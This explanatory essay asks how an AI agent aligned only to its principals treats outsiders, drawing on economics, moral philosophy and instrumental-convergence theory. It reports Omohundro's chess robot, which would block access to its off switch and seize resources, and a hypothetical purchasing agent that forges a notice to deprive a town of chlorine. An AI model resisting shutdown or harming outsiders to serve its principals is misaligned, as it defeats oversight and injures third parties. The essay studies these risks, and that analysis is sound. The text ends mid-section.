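# What an AI aligned only to its principals does to everyone else: indifference, competition for resources and active harm

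## Who an aligned agent works for

An AI agent is software that acts for somebody, doing things such as placing orders, sending messages, moving money, and writing and running code. AI alignment is the field that studies how to make such systems reliably pursue the goals people intend for them. Most work in the field is about the relationship between the agent and whoever it serves. Even when that relationship goes well, the agent's actions affect other people, and economists, lawyers and philosophers have joined computer scientists in trying to work out what those effects would be.

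Suppose a company that sells swimming-pool supplies leaves its purchasing to an AI agent. In February the agent forecasts that chlorine will be scarce in the summer, so it buys heavily from the region's two distributors. It pays the asking price, breaks no law and deceives nobody, and the company never runs out. A nearby town buys chlorine from the same distributors to treat its drinking water. By June the price has doubled, and the town's fixed budget covers only half of what the waterworks needs. The agent has done its purchasing job flawlessly. Nobody at the company wished the town harm or thought about it at all, and the agent's instructions did not mention it.

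The company is the agent's *principal*, a person or body that an agent acts for and whose interests it has the job of serving. The town is an *outsider*, or non-principal, which means anyone the agent's actions affect who is not one of its principals. The distributors are also outsiders, although they benefited. An agent is *narrowly aligned* when it reliably pursues its principals' interests and gives outsiders only the weight that its principals give them. If the company's owners had cared about the waterworks, a narrowly aligned agent would have taken the waterworks into account on their behalf, and would perhaps have bought less or asked first.

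"Principal" and "agent" are old terms from agency law. As Riedl and Desai (2025) explain in *AI Agents and the Law*, the relationship begins when two people agree that one will act on the other's behalf and under the other's control. The agent then owes the principal a duty of loyalty. If you send someone to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 and they find them for $9,000, they may not bill you the full sum and keep the difference. Agency law also covers the people the agent deals with, who have an interest in knowing that a principal exists so that they can decide whether to do business with that principal. The principal's authority never overrides the law, and a human agent who misbehaves can face fines or prison, which a software agent cannot. Riedl and Desai complain that computer science has a well-developed account of how to get an agent to do what its principal wants, but very little on loyalty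 or third parties.

The gap seems to exist in deployed systems as well as in theory. The person who needs a remedy for an agent's action is often not the person who permitted it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a study of how agents behave under reduced supervision, found 30 artifacts in its corpus in which effects on third parties were plainly visible. Those third parties rarely got notice, legal standing or a way to challenge what the agent had done.

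### Externalities

Economists call the town's trouble an *externality*, an effect on people who did not agree to it and are not compensated for it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the term to a purchasing agent much like the one above, noting that a single order changes the vendor's book, a rival's revenue and the manufacturer's cash, as well as the risk to workers if the product is critical to safety. None of these people took part in the delegation that authorised the order.

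A *technological* externality, such as smoke or noise, affects people directly, through the physical world or through what somebody does to them, while a *pecuniary* externality affects them only through market prices. If the company had pumped so much groundwater that the town's well failed, the effect would have been technological. Since it only bought chlorine and so raised the price, the effect was pecuniary. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, give wages as their example of a pecuniary externality. AI systems that displace jobs without creating enough new ones reduce the demand for labour, and pay falls even for people who have no contact with the systems. Textbooks usually treat pecuniary externalities as no cause for alarm in themselves, because the distributors gain exactly what the town loses on every drum of chlorine it still buys. The waterworks is still half empty,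 though, even if those gains and losses cancel out in total.

An externality can also be good. A tool that helps scientists make discoveries may do far more for the public than for its developer. Korinek and Balwit want somebody to weigh the harm to others against the benefits, which nobody did in the chlorine case. They do not want to eliminate every harmful externality, because a system that creates a great deal of value and displaces a few jobs may well be worth having.

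### Direct and social alignment

Korinek, an economist, and Balwit use externalities to divide the alignment problem in two. An AI system has *direct alignment* when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whether or not it imposes externalities on others. It has *social alignment* when its goals are consistent with the broader goals of society and account for the welfare of everyone it affects. They use "operator" to mean whoever creates, runs and controls the system, and acknowledge that different bodies may fill these roles.

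Two invented developers illustrate the distinction between direct and social alignment. Ted builds a system to screen résumés. He wants it to be free of racial bias, so he removes race from the training data, but the system uses names, addresses and schools that correlate with race, and its hiring decisions are still biased. This is a failure of direct alignment, since Ted did not get what he wanted. Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network. He keeps running it after learning that it is sharply increasing political polarisation. This is a failure of social alignment, because the system did what Mark wanted but harmed other people.

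Direct failures can hurt outsiders as well as the operator. Ted's screener, for example, treats job applicants unfairly. Korinek and Balwit also tell a second version of Mark's story, in which the polarisation dismays him. The software and the damage are the same as before, but the case is now a failure of direct alignment, because Mark set a goal that was too narrow for what he himself cared about. Since the same harm can come from either kind of failure, one has to know what the operator wanted to tell which has occurred. The remedy also depends on what the operator wanted. Better engineering would help Ted and the dismayed Mark, but it would do nothing about the version in which Mark does not mind the polarisation.

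A narrowly aligned agent is one for which direct alignment has fully succeeded. Korinek and Balwit list three ways direct alignment can fail: the principal may misjudge their own goals, the principal may convey them badly, or the agent may translate them into the wrong actions. None of these failures occurred in the chlorine case.

Not every loss to an outsider is a failure of social alignment. Korinek and Balwit describe two large corporations in fierce competition, each with its own AI system. When one improves its system, it takes market share from the other, which is a large negative externality. Society permits this, within the law, because competition tends to benefit consumers, so the system can be socially aligned even if it ruins a rival. By that standard, the pool-supply company's agent is a hard case. Society permits firms to stock up, but most people would probably say that drinking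 water comes before swimming pools, and no rule required the agent to put drinking water first.

### "What H wants"

The standard definitions of alignment mostly leave open whether the town counts. In a 2018 post, *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an influential definition, under which an AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, when A is trying to do what H wants it to do. Christiano says this is narrower than other definitions. It covers the system's motives but not its knowledge or skill. He compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what H wants but may still misread an instruction or overlook a bad side effect. Under this definition, a side effect counts as bad only if H would think it bad.

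Christiano framed it this way to isolate one technical problem, which is reasonable. Confusion arises when writers start using H to mean everybody without saying so. Interviewed on the podcast AXRP in 2021, Christiano started with an AI that tries to do what "you" want, moved on to what "we" want, and gave as his stereotypical failure an AI working at cross purposes to humanity. Korinek and Balwit find the same ambiguity in Stuart Russell, who writes of machines whose objectives are imperfectly aligned with "our own"; in Brian Christian, who wants models to capture "our norms and values"; and in Evan Hubinger, whose aligned agent avoids actions that "we" would judge to be bad. None of the three makes clear whether "we" means the operator, some representative group or the whole species. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is an exception. This 2004 proposal would aim AI at what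 people would want if they knew more and had grown up farther together, and Korinek and Balwit read it as a form of social alignment.

*AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), a forum post by a writer with a background in evolutionary psychology, asks whether an AI should be aligned with whoever bought it, whoever uses it most, or whoever it affects most. One example is a system that gives tactical advice to an army platoon. The Pentagon bought it, a lieutenant and some sergeants use it, and around them are a few hundred enemy soldiers and a few thousand civilians, whose interests may or may not figure in anything the system has learned. A commenter replied that aligning an AI with its buyer is fine in the near term, and that the AI to worry about is the kind that will shape the whole future. This sounds right for one system that runs a town's traffic lights, but it is less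 reassuring if such systems come to do most of an economy's buying and selling, since each could be harmless on its own and together they could still leave distributors out of stock.

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), the philosopher Travis LaCroix argues that a better definition cannot cure the vagueness. Every claim that a system is aligned has to name the people it is aligned with, LaCroix argues, because one system can be well aligned relative to one party and misaligned relative to another. LaCroix uses "principal" more broadly than the law does, to cover both "shareholders", who create, deploy, use or profit from a system, and "stakeholders", whom it merely affects. In LaCroix's view, misalignment is worst when those two groups are different people. In the narrower legal sense, stakeholders are outsiders unless the agent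 also acts for them.

Even a paying customer may not be someone the agent works for. Riedl and Desai imagine a shopping agent that finds an item at $425 and at $450 and picks the $450 offer because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the seller. The agent performs well for its deployer, but the customer who asked for the item pays $25 more and never learns of the cheaper offer.

### The weight on outsiders

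A small formula keeps these cases apart. Suppose the agent chooses whatever action makes the following sum as large as possible:

$$V = \sum_{i \in P} a_i u_i + w \sum_{j \in O} u_j, \qquad a_i > 0$$

Here $P$ is the set of principals and $O$ the set of outsiders, $u$ stands for a person's welfare, and each principal $i$ has a positive weight $a_i$. The number $w$ is the weight on outsiders. If $w = 0$ the agent is *indifferent*: nothing that happens to outsiders changes what it prefers. If $w$ is negative it is *hostile*, and their losses count as gains. A positive $w$ means some degree of concern, which may be very small. (The moral difference between indifference and hostility is a separate matter.)

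Suppose that buying the chlorine early is worth $100,000 to the company and costs the town the equivalent of $300,000. If the company's weight is 1 and the town's is $w$, the purchase changes $V$ by $100{,}000 - 300{,}000w$. An indifferent agent ($w = 0$) buys, and so does an agent with $w = 0.1$, for which the purchase is still worth $70,000. The agent holds back only when $w$ is above one third. An agent with $w = -0.1$ would spend up to $30,000 of the company's money to leave the town short, even if the company got nothing out of it.

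For a narrowly aligned agent, $w$ comes from the principals. Korinek and Balwit note that most people are neither pure egoists nor saints, and that their concern for others ranges from minor to perfect altruism, where another person's welfare counts as much as one's own. Direct alignment takes outsiders into account only as much as the operator does. With a perfectly altruistic operator, direct and social alignment would in principle coincide, but Korinek and Balwit add that such a person would become a dictator as soon as their idea of what society wants diverged from what it actually wants.

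The formula simplifies a good deal. It uses a single $w$ for everyone other than the principals, though a real agent might treat a rival firm, a supplier and a stranger quite differently. It assumes that welfare can be added up across people, which is contested. Present-day language models do not compute such a sum internally; the formula only describes their behaviour as if they did. It also leaves out rules, such as a rule against lying, which remove some actions from consideration. An agent with $w = 0$ will then take whichever remaining action suits its principals best, however bad that is for others.

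The distinction between weights and rules helps interpret AI developers' stated aims. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), written largely by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It names three types of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users. Others in a conversation are non-principals, such as the second party when Claude translates for the first. The document separates the people whose instructions count from the people whose interests count, and it puts third parties in the latter group. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing its interests. In the formula, the other side's interests therefore get a positive weight $w$, smaller than the weight on the principals.

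OpenAI has relied more on rules. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) states that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. The models follow a chain of command, within hard limits that forbid things like contributing to catastrophes or direct physical harm. OpenAI argues that if a model obeyed or refused according to the company's view of the social good, the company would be deciding many moral questions for everyone else. In October, it rebuilt the guidance around five values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, but another value is care, which includes attention to the circumstances of those affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

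So neither company says it wants an agent aligned only to its principals. But these are statements of intent, and both companies concede that their models do not always behave as the documents describe. Anthropic adds that the constitution does not fully fit some of its specialised models.

### Two expectations

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. *The default outcome for aligned AGI still looks pretty bad*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, asks what would happen to the rest of humanity if people learned to align AGI with its creator's wishes but failed to align it with humanity as a whole.

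The post's author is pessimistic about who an aligned agent would work for. Most of the organisations in the race seek profit, and the author points to social media companies as evidence that profit and the public interest can conflict. Removing the profit motive would hardly help. The first people with access to the strongest systems would use them to become smarter and to stop ageing. This would help them acquire more resources, above all computing power, which would make them smarter still. Several such people would probably fight over resources, and that kind of fight favours whoever is willing to do anything to win. None of this requires anyone to hate the people who lose out. The author sees a benevolent dictatorship as the best case.

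A commenter under the post expected a much milder outcome, "universe-poverty". Most people would have no say over the stars and galaxies, but they would not die or suffer. They would live in what we would regard as material abundance, on something like a universal basic income. Only active sadists would refuse to provide this, since it would take almost none of the resources of the people in control. The commenter was less sure what would happen if the population kept growing until each person's share became thin. Another commenter thought that power mostly frees people to do what they were already inclined to do, and that many would be inclined to help.

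The milder forecast overlooks agents whose $w$ in the formula is exactly zero. Sadists, whom the commenter sets aside, have a negative $w$, and people who would gladly pay a trivial sum to keep everyone else comfortable have a small positive $w$. An agent with $w$ at zero places no value on outsiders' comfort in itself, so it would leave them in comfort only if doing so cost nothing or was useful to its principals.

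## Indifference, hostility and harm

An agent that gives outsiders zero weight has no reason either to spare them or to hurt them. Indifference describes the agent's preferences, while harm is something that happens to people, so one indifferent agent can produce several different outcomes. People who worry about such agents often ask whether they would bring "indifference or active harm", which mistakenly treats indifference as the mild outcome and harm as the severe one.

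Suppose the pool-supply company's purchasing agent gives no weight to the town's interests. If the waterworks buys from other distributors, the agent leaves it alone. If they share distributors, the agent leaves the town short as a by-product of stocking the company's shelves. If the distributors reserve some chlorine for the waterworks, the agent might send them a forged notice cancelling the town's order, so that the reserved stock goes on sale. This is active harm, because the agent targets the town and its plan works only if the town goes without. The agent is still just as indifferent to the town, and whether the forgery would benefit the company depends on the resources and risks involved.

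A hostile agent would want the waterworks to run out of chlorine even if the company already had all it could sell. It might still do nothing if it had no opportunity, or if the company would lose too much if somebody found out. A little concern for the town doesn't guarantee good behaviour either, since the agent that gave the town a weight of 0.1 still bought the chlorine.

An agent's attitude and plan are easier to see when the harm fails to happen. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), the philosopher Philippa Foot describes the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from a track with five workmen on it to a track with one. The driver steers towards the one. If that man finds a foothold on the side of the tunnel and survives, the driver does not get off and kill him. Foot compares the driver with a judge who can stop a murderous riot only by framing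 an innocent person and having him executed. If the hanging fails, the judge has to find another way to kill him.

An agent that harms outsiders as a by-product, like the driver, does nothing more if they escape. An agent that needs the harm as a means, like the judge, will try again unless it finds an easier way to reach the same goal. A hostile agent will also try again, and no alternative will satisfy it, because the harm was its goal. But nobody can count on an indifferent agent to choose a harmless plan, because if two plans serve its principals equally well and only one ruins the town, it has no reason to prefer the harmless one.

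### Doing harm and allowing it

Most people in rich countries let strangers starve, in that they could send money and do not. Foot thinks there is surely something wrong with us for this, but that it would be nonsense to equate it with sending the strangers poisoned food. Here, someone *allows* a harm when they could stop a sequence of events already under way but do not. The distinction between causing and allowing harm is not quite the same as that between doing something and doing nothing, since an actor who stays at home instead of turning up has spoiled the performance, not merely allowed it to be spoiled.

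Foot explains the difference by distinguishing negative duties not to injure people from positive duties to help them. We generally owe strangers much more in negative duties than in positive ones. The tram driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can. The judge could avoid injuring anyone, and would be injuring one person to help others. In the same way, a hospital may divide a scarce drug among five patients when a sixth needs the whole supply to survive, but it may not kill someone to make a serum for the five. Foot allows for exceptions. She considers parents who let their child starve to be murderers, and she does not claim that one may never injure one person to help others, whatever is at stake. Warren Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, later defended a rights-based version of the distinction, in which harmful action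 is harder to justify than harmful inaction.

Indifference to outsiders gives an agent no more reason to avoid harming them than to help them. People who hope that an indifferent agent would leave everyone else alone roughly have in mind an agent that meets every negative duty to outsiders and no positive ones. It would let a stranger drown but would never push one in. If an indifferent agent does refrain from pushing strangers in, it does so because of a rule, a penalty or the wishes of its principals.

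In a short reply to Foot about the scarce drug, G. E. M. Anscombe asked whether people who get no help have any complaint. She thinks that if the doctor gives the whole dose to the one patient who needs all of it, none of the other five can say the doctor owed it to them, so the doctor has wronged nobody. But if the doctor gives it to no one, all six can complain, because the drug was there to meet a human need and went to waste. Anscombe adds that a choice between people can still be wrong if it expresses contempt for those left out.

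This is more lenient than Foot's view, but it would not clear the purchasing agent of blame, because Anscombe's patient needs the drug to stay alive and the chlorine went to swimming pools. The town's complaint would be even stronger if some of the chlorine was still in the company's warehouse in September.

### Intending harm and foreseeing it

The *doctrine of double effect* distinguishes harm that someone intends, as an end or as a means, from harm that they merely foresee. It goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who held that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence provided they intend to save their own life and not to kill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives two modern cases. A terror bomber kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, while a tactical bomber attacks a military target knowing that the bombs will kill just as many civilians nearby.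 Supporters hold that only the tactical bomber may go ahead.

Even the tactical bomber has to meet some conditions. In traditional versions of the doctrine of double effect, the act must be good or at least neutral in itself, the person must not intend the harm, the harm must not be the means to the good, and the good must be large enough to justify the harm. Michael Walzer added that people must try to keep the harm small, even if they have to run extra risks or give up some of the benefit.

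Because of these last two requirements, double effect is a worse excuse for an indifferent agent than it seems. The company could truthfully say that nobody intended the town to go short of clean water, but the agent gave the town's loss no weight. It never considered whether the benefit was large enough to justify the harm, so the benefit could have outweighed the harm only by luck. It also would not have given up a dollar of profit to make the loss smaller.

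Foot uses a real case to show that not intending a death may excuse very little. Some merchants sold cooking oil that they knew was poisonous, and people died. Foot then imagines unemployed gravediggers who get hold of the same oil and pass it around to create orders for graves. The gravediggers needed people to die and the merchants did not, but Foot points out that both would count as murderers, morally and legally. Neither group had to hate its victims, and both could have been completely indifferent to them.

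Foot once found the arguments for double effect conclusive, but gave up the doctrine partly because of cases like this one. A hospital can save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but doing so releases lethal fumes into the room of another patient, whom the staff cannot move. That patient's death would be only a side effect, yet making the gas still seems wrong. Foot concludes that intention plays "only a quite subsidiary role" in such judgements, and that the difference between injuring people and failing to help them matters far more.

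It is also hard to say exactly what someone intends. Foot imagines potholers trapped in a flooding cave behind a fat man stuck in its mouth. They plan to use dynamite and explain that they do not want to kill him, only to blow him into small pieces. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett made a subtler version of this argument, saying that the terror bomber only needs the civilians to *seem* dead until the war is over. Jeff McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, warns that if people intend only what their plan strictly requires, the doctrine becomes "limitlessly permissive", because hardly any plan strictly requires that someone suffer. This excuse would be especially easy to make for software. An agent that corners a market needs customers to pay more, but its plan does not require them to go hungry.

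The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports research by Joshua Knobe showing that people are more likely to say someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of it. If a driver diverted a tram onto a workman to save a rare wildflower, many people would be tempted to say the driver intended the workman's death. They would not say so if the driver had done it to save five lives. The same bias will probably affect accusations that an AI agent "deliberately" harmed someone.

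### Useful people and people in the way

In a companion paper to the one on doing and allowing, Quinn tried to defend double effect by revising what the agent has to intend. In *direct* harmful agency, people come to harm at least partly because someone deliberately involves them in something to serve his own purpose. The harm need not be useful to him. The terror bomber intends the bombs to explode among the civilians, which is enough to make his agency direct, whether or not he thinks they must actually die. In *indirect* harmful agency, the victims have no such role in the plan, or their role does not contribute to their harm. The tactical bomber's plan would work just as well if the civilians were away.

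Quinn further divided direct agency into *opportunistic* agency, which benefits from the victim's presence, and *eliminative* agency, which removes an obstacle that the victim presents. Peter Tramel (2017), in a review of Seth Lazar's book *Sparing Civilians* that has the same title, gives a convenient test, which is whether the killer could have had the same benefit if the victim had not been there. Someone who pushes a heavy man in front of a trolley to stop it could not have stopped it without him, so the killing is opportunistic. Someone who diverts the trolley onto a side track, killing a person there, would have had the same benefit if the track had been empty. Lazar calls this killing eliminative, but he uses the word more broadly than Quinn, who would count the killing as indirect.

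Lazar, like Quinn, thinks it is worse to use people than to remove them. Alec Walen quotes Lazar's rough figures in *Eliminative Killing and the Targeting of Noncombatants* (2017). It might be permissible to kill one person in order to remove them (eliminative killing) if that saves four lives besides your own, but to kill someone in order to use them (opportunistic killing), you would have to save many more.

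An indifferent agent can treat outsiders as obstacles or as resources, and they would experience the two quite differently. The agent wants people who are in its way to leave and loses interest in them once they have gone, but it wants useful people to stay and may try to stop them from leaving.

Quinn objects to direct agency because it treats people as if they were available for one's own purposes. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, doubt that this makes it harder to justify than harming people as a side effect. They imagine a bomb in a library, close to some valuable books. In one version, we ask Mary, who knows nothing about the bomb, to fetch the box containing it, and it kills her once she has carried it clear of the books. In another, we move the bomb ourselves to the table where Mary is working, and it kills her there. Only the first plan uses Mary, but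 she consents to the danger in neither, and Fischer and colleagues find the two equally hard to justify. They suggest that the second is objectionable partly because her death serves no purpose. This seems right, and it counts against the idea that indifference is a way of respecting people, since ignoring Mary while putting a bomb on her table is about as disrespectful as using her.

Quinn adds that direct agency makes an act worse only if the act would violate somebody's rights anyway. Without this restriction, his theory would imply that a court acts wrongly when it summons people for jury duty, since it deliberately involves them in its plans and takes away some of their liberty. Much ordinary competition would be wrong too. McMahan thinks the restriction permits too much. In his example, a nephew asks his wealthy uncle to go out into a storm and roll up the car windows. Asking this favour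 violates no right, but if the nephew asks because he hopes that lightning will strike his uncle and he will inherit, his purpose seems to change the morality of the act entirely. McMahan therefore holds that a harmful intention by itself counts against an act, unless something cancels it, such as the victim's guilt or consent. He suggests that participants in games and markets may implicitly consent to certain kinds of harm.

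### Four cases

A construction firm that builds over an anthill harms the ants rather than merely failing to help them, since nothing was threatening them before the diggers arrived. Their deaths are a by-product if the firm pours the concrete without checking for ants, but if it poisons the colony first to protect the foundations, it kills them because they are in the way. The ants have no legal claim to the ground, and whether they have a moral one probably depends on whether they can feel anything, which nobody knows.

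Draining a shared well also does harm, but here the victims are people, and their claim depends on where they live. In a case that reached the Texas Supreme Court in 1904, a railway had dug a large well on its own land and pumped about 25,000 gallons a day for its locomotives and workshops. The household well of a neighbour named East dried up. The court sided with the railway, holding that landowners could pump whatever water lay beneath their property. If the law had treated the groundwater as shared, the same pumping would have violated East's claim to it.

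Buying up all the grain in a famine is harder to classify. A merchant who already owns a full granary and will not share it merely fails to help. A buyer who empties the shops does more than that, even though the famine is already under way, because people who could have bought food that morning now cannot. They had no property right in the grain, only enough money to buy it at the old price, but people can starve when they lose the ability to buy food.

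The buyer's purpose matters too. If the company wants the grain for its own workers, everyone else's hunger is a by-product, and Anscombe might say that nobody was wronged. If it wants to resell the grain at ten times the price, it is using the hungry, since the scheme would earn nothing without them. Under Quinn's theory, the scheme is still not especially objectionable unless the hungry have some right to food, because each purchase is lawful and each seller is willing. Under McMahan's account, it can be objectionable if the hungry have not consented to the market's rules. It would be strange to say that they have, since they cannot choose to go without food.

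A landlord's agent evicts tenants, with proper notice, when their lease runs out because another tenant will pay more. The tenants are in the way, and the landlord would have been glad to find the building empty. The landlord could argue that eviction only stops providing them with housing, which is closer to not helping them than to injuring them. That is plausible if the tenants move out quietly, but less so if bailiffs carry their furniture into the street. The tenants had a claim to their home, but it expired on a date they had agreed to. They may still end up worse off than East, who presumably could dig a deeper well.

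The law would let an agent do everything in these four cases, at least in Texas. The ants, East, the hungry and the tenants all depended on something they had no right to keep, so a rule that an agent must respect everybody's rights would not protect them.

### How people treat animals

Humans' treatment of animals is a large-scale example of what happens to outsiders when a much more capable group cares about them only weakly. Most people have some concern for animals. Many countries ban cruelty to them, and some shoppers pay extra for free-range eggs. But this concern is usually small, and it is inconsistent, since people who love their dogs also eat pork.

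Habitat loss is mainly a by-product of people wanting land for other uses. When they clear a forest, the animals that lived there starve or fail to breed. IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses the state of nature, concluded in 2019 that changes in land use had damaged nature on land more than anything else had, and that around a million species faced extinction. The conservation charity WWF reported in 2024 that the wildlife populations in its index had shrunk by an average of 73% between 1970 and 2020.

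People farm and fish because they have a use for the animals. They slaughter more than 80 billion land animals for food each year, most of them chickens, according to figures from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Estimates of the annual catch of wild fish range from about one trillion to two trillion. Nobody has a comparable count of the animals that people torment for pleasure, but even tens of millions a year would be less than a thousandth of the number of land animals slaughtered.

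Using animals almost certainly kills more of them than cruelty does, and probably more than habitat loss. Habitat loss is worse for wild populations and whole species on land, and it is harder to count because much of the loss consists of animals that were never born. A large part of habitat loss comes from the same industry that uses animals, since agriculture takes up nearly half of the world's habitable land, and most of that is pasture or grows animal feed.

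A group can therefore do enormous harm to outsiders with almost no hostility, and even with a little goodwill. But the analogy with animals has serious gaps as a forecast of how AI agents would treat people, because animals cannot trade, vote or sue. Farmers can cage hens for their eggs because a hen cannot sell the eggs herself or leave for a better farm. Employers have to pay useful workers, who can refuse, bargain or go elsewhere. People keep that protection only as long as they have something to sell and the power to withhold it.

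Farmers also want animals mostly for their bodies, while an agent's principals would be more likely to want other people's money, land, work or attention. Most farm animals exist only because people bred them for use, whereas the people whom AI agents might harm already exist and have had some say in the laws that the agents' owners must obey.

### Whether the distinctions matter

To the victims, many of these distinctions can seem unimportant. The town has half the chlorine it needs whether the agent overlooked it, tricked it or hated it. Foot's hospital patient still dies even though the fumes are a side effect, and Foot expects that the relatives would win if they sued. To measure how much damage AI agents do to outsiders, it makes sense to count the losses and ignore the agents' attitudes.

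An agent's attitudes matter more for blame than for whether its acts are permissible. Walen compares three bystanders who each divert a trolley from five people towards one man on a side track. A benevolent bystander does it to save the five, and regrets the death. A mixed-motive bystander hates the man but acts mainly to save the five. A malicious bystander acts only to kill him, though she would not do it unless the act were justified anyway. Walen would praise the benevolent bystander, both praise and blame the mixed-motive one, and blame the malicious one most. He thinks it at least plausible that the malicious bystander acts impermissibly, since the man may have a claim against being killed out of malice. But he also holds that a bad motive cannot turn an otherwise permissible act into a serious wrong. If so, outsiders should care first about which acts an agent may perform, and only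 then about why it performs them.

The way an agent brings about harm may also affect how much harm people will tolerate for a given benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-defence lists several distinctions that most non-consequentialist philosophers accept at least in part. For example, causing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, and using someone is harder to justify than harming them without using them. Criminal law also distinguishes between degrees of fault. With AI agents, questions about intention will mostly concern the people behind the software. An owner who told an agent to cut off a rival's resources deserves a different response from one who never thought about the rival.

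The agent's attitude also affects which remedies work. In the chlorine example, the purchase is worth $100,000 to the company and costs the town $300,000. If the authorities charge the company a fee for the purchase, an indifferent agent stops buying once the fee exceeds $100,000. The hostile agent with a weight of −0.1 continues until the fee exceeds $130,000, because it counts a tenth of the town's loss as a gain. If the purchase is worth nothing to the company, a one-dollar fee stops the indifferent agent but not the hostile one. A fee equal to the town's full loss would stop both.

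## Why an indifferent agent does not leave others alone

The usual argument is that an indifferent agent would interfere with outsiders because they depend on resources it can use. Outsiders need land, water, energy and money, and more of any of these would help the agent with almost anything its principals want.

In a 2008 lecture, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro describes a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess while it is switched off, so it would try to stop anyone from reaching the switch. It would also try to get more space, time, matter and energy, because they help with almost any goal, and its goal gives it no reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

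*The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), makes two general claims. The *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so an agent will not become kind just by becoming clever. The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that some things, including resources, are useful for so many goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet would have a reason to gather resources from elsewhere, since it could use them to defend the planet or to work out better ways of running it. Bostrom adds in a footnote that human beings might be threats to such an agent and that "they certainly constitute physical resources". Yudkowsky made the same point when he wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for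 something else" (quoted in Nate Soares, *But why would the AI kill us?*, 2023).

These writers were mostly thinking of AI systems with unintended goals. The argument applies at least as well to a narrowly aligned agent, since its principals usually want things that money, land and energy can provide. But an agent will not always take what would be useful to it, and two mathematical models help identify when it will.

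### A universe of regions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models the universe as a set of regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent chooses an action for each region. The agent also divides a stock of resources among the regions, and what it can do in a region depends on what it has allocated there. Its actions change the region's state and may use up resources, produce new ones, or both. Resources are anything that lets the agent do more, including tools and techniques as well as fuel.

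The agent gives the final state of each region a score and adds up the scores:

$$U(s) = U_1(s_1) + U_2(s_2) + \dots + U_n(s_n)$$

The agent then follows whichever possible strategy has the highest total. It is *indifferent* to a region if that region's score is constant, so that nothing that happens there can change the total. If only outsiders live in the region, this corresponds to a weight of $w = 0$ in the earlier formula.

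The agent may still have a reason to act in a region it is indifferent to, because it can use that region's resources elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a *cheap lunch* as a series of actions in one region that never uses up resources and eventually produces new ones. It may require some resources to start, as fishing requires a net, but the agent gets them back. A cheap lunch that requires no starting resources is a *free lunch*.

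Their main result, Theorem 2, is about when the agent is bound to help itself. Let $u$ be the best total it could achieve in all the other regions if it took nothing from this one. Suppose that three things are true:

- There is a more ambitious plan for the other regions that would score higher than $u$.
- A cheap lunch in this region would supply the extra resources for that plan by the time the plan needs them.
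- The cheap lunch would tie up only resources that the plan leaves idle.

If the agent is indifferent to the region, then every optimal strategy takes something from it. A strategy that takes nothing scores at most $u$ elsewhere, plus the region's constant. The ambitious plan combined with the cheap lunch scores more than $u$ elsewhere, plus the same constant, so it is better. An agent with some concern for the region might decide that the damage outweighed the gain, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that a small enough concern makes no difference.

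Theorem 2 guarantees only that the agent takes something, and picking one apple would be enough. Whether the inhabitants suffer depends on how the agent takes it, which the theorem leaves open. The definition of a cheap lunch also assumes away most of the difficulty. It requires each action to leave the agent with at least what it put in. Taken literally, this excludes even solar panels, which take energy to build and only later return it, although they are the kind of thing Benson-Tilsen and Soares have in mind.

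They get a much stronger result in a toy example called the Bit Universe, where every region is a row of bits, each 0 or 1. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it permanently and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about, which do not include region *h*, where we can suppose the humans live.

Suppose there are only two regions, *h* and the agent's home, with four bits each, and all four home bits are 0. If the agent keeps out of *h*, it has to burn its own bits for energy. Its best score is then 2, from burning two bits and flipping the other two. If it instead burns all four bits in *h*, leaving nothing there, it can flip all four bits at home and score 4.

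Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that this happens quite generally. If the other regions start with at least as many 0s as *h* has bits, every optimal strategy burns all the bits in *h*, or all but one. Suppose a strategy leaves two. If a 0 remains in another region, the agent could have burned one of the two bits to flip it. If no 0 remains, the agent must have burned at least one bit outside *h*, because *h* alone did not supply enough energy to flip all the 0s. It would have done better to keep that outside bit and burn one of the two leftover bits instead, burning the other to flip the outside bit to 1 if necessary.

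An agent that did care about *h* would not leave it alone either. It would set some of its bits to 1 and burn the rest, regardless of how the inhabitants wanted them arranged. Similarly, an agent whose principals loved a town's old harbour but not the town's residents might preserve the harbour and evict everyone living around it.

### A shared budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) starts from a different problem, in which a person gives a robot an incomplete description of what they want. One example is a system that ranks content for users. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the well-being of the community, but the last two are hard to measure, so the system's objective includes only revenue and engagement. All four depend on the same limited supply of user attention and screen space. Once that supply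 is fully used, the system can increase one of the four only by reducing another.

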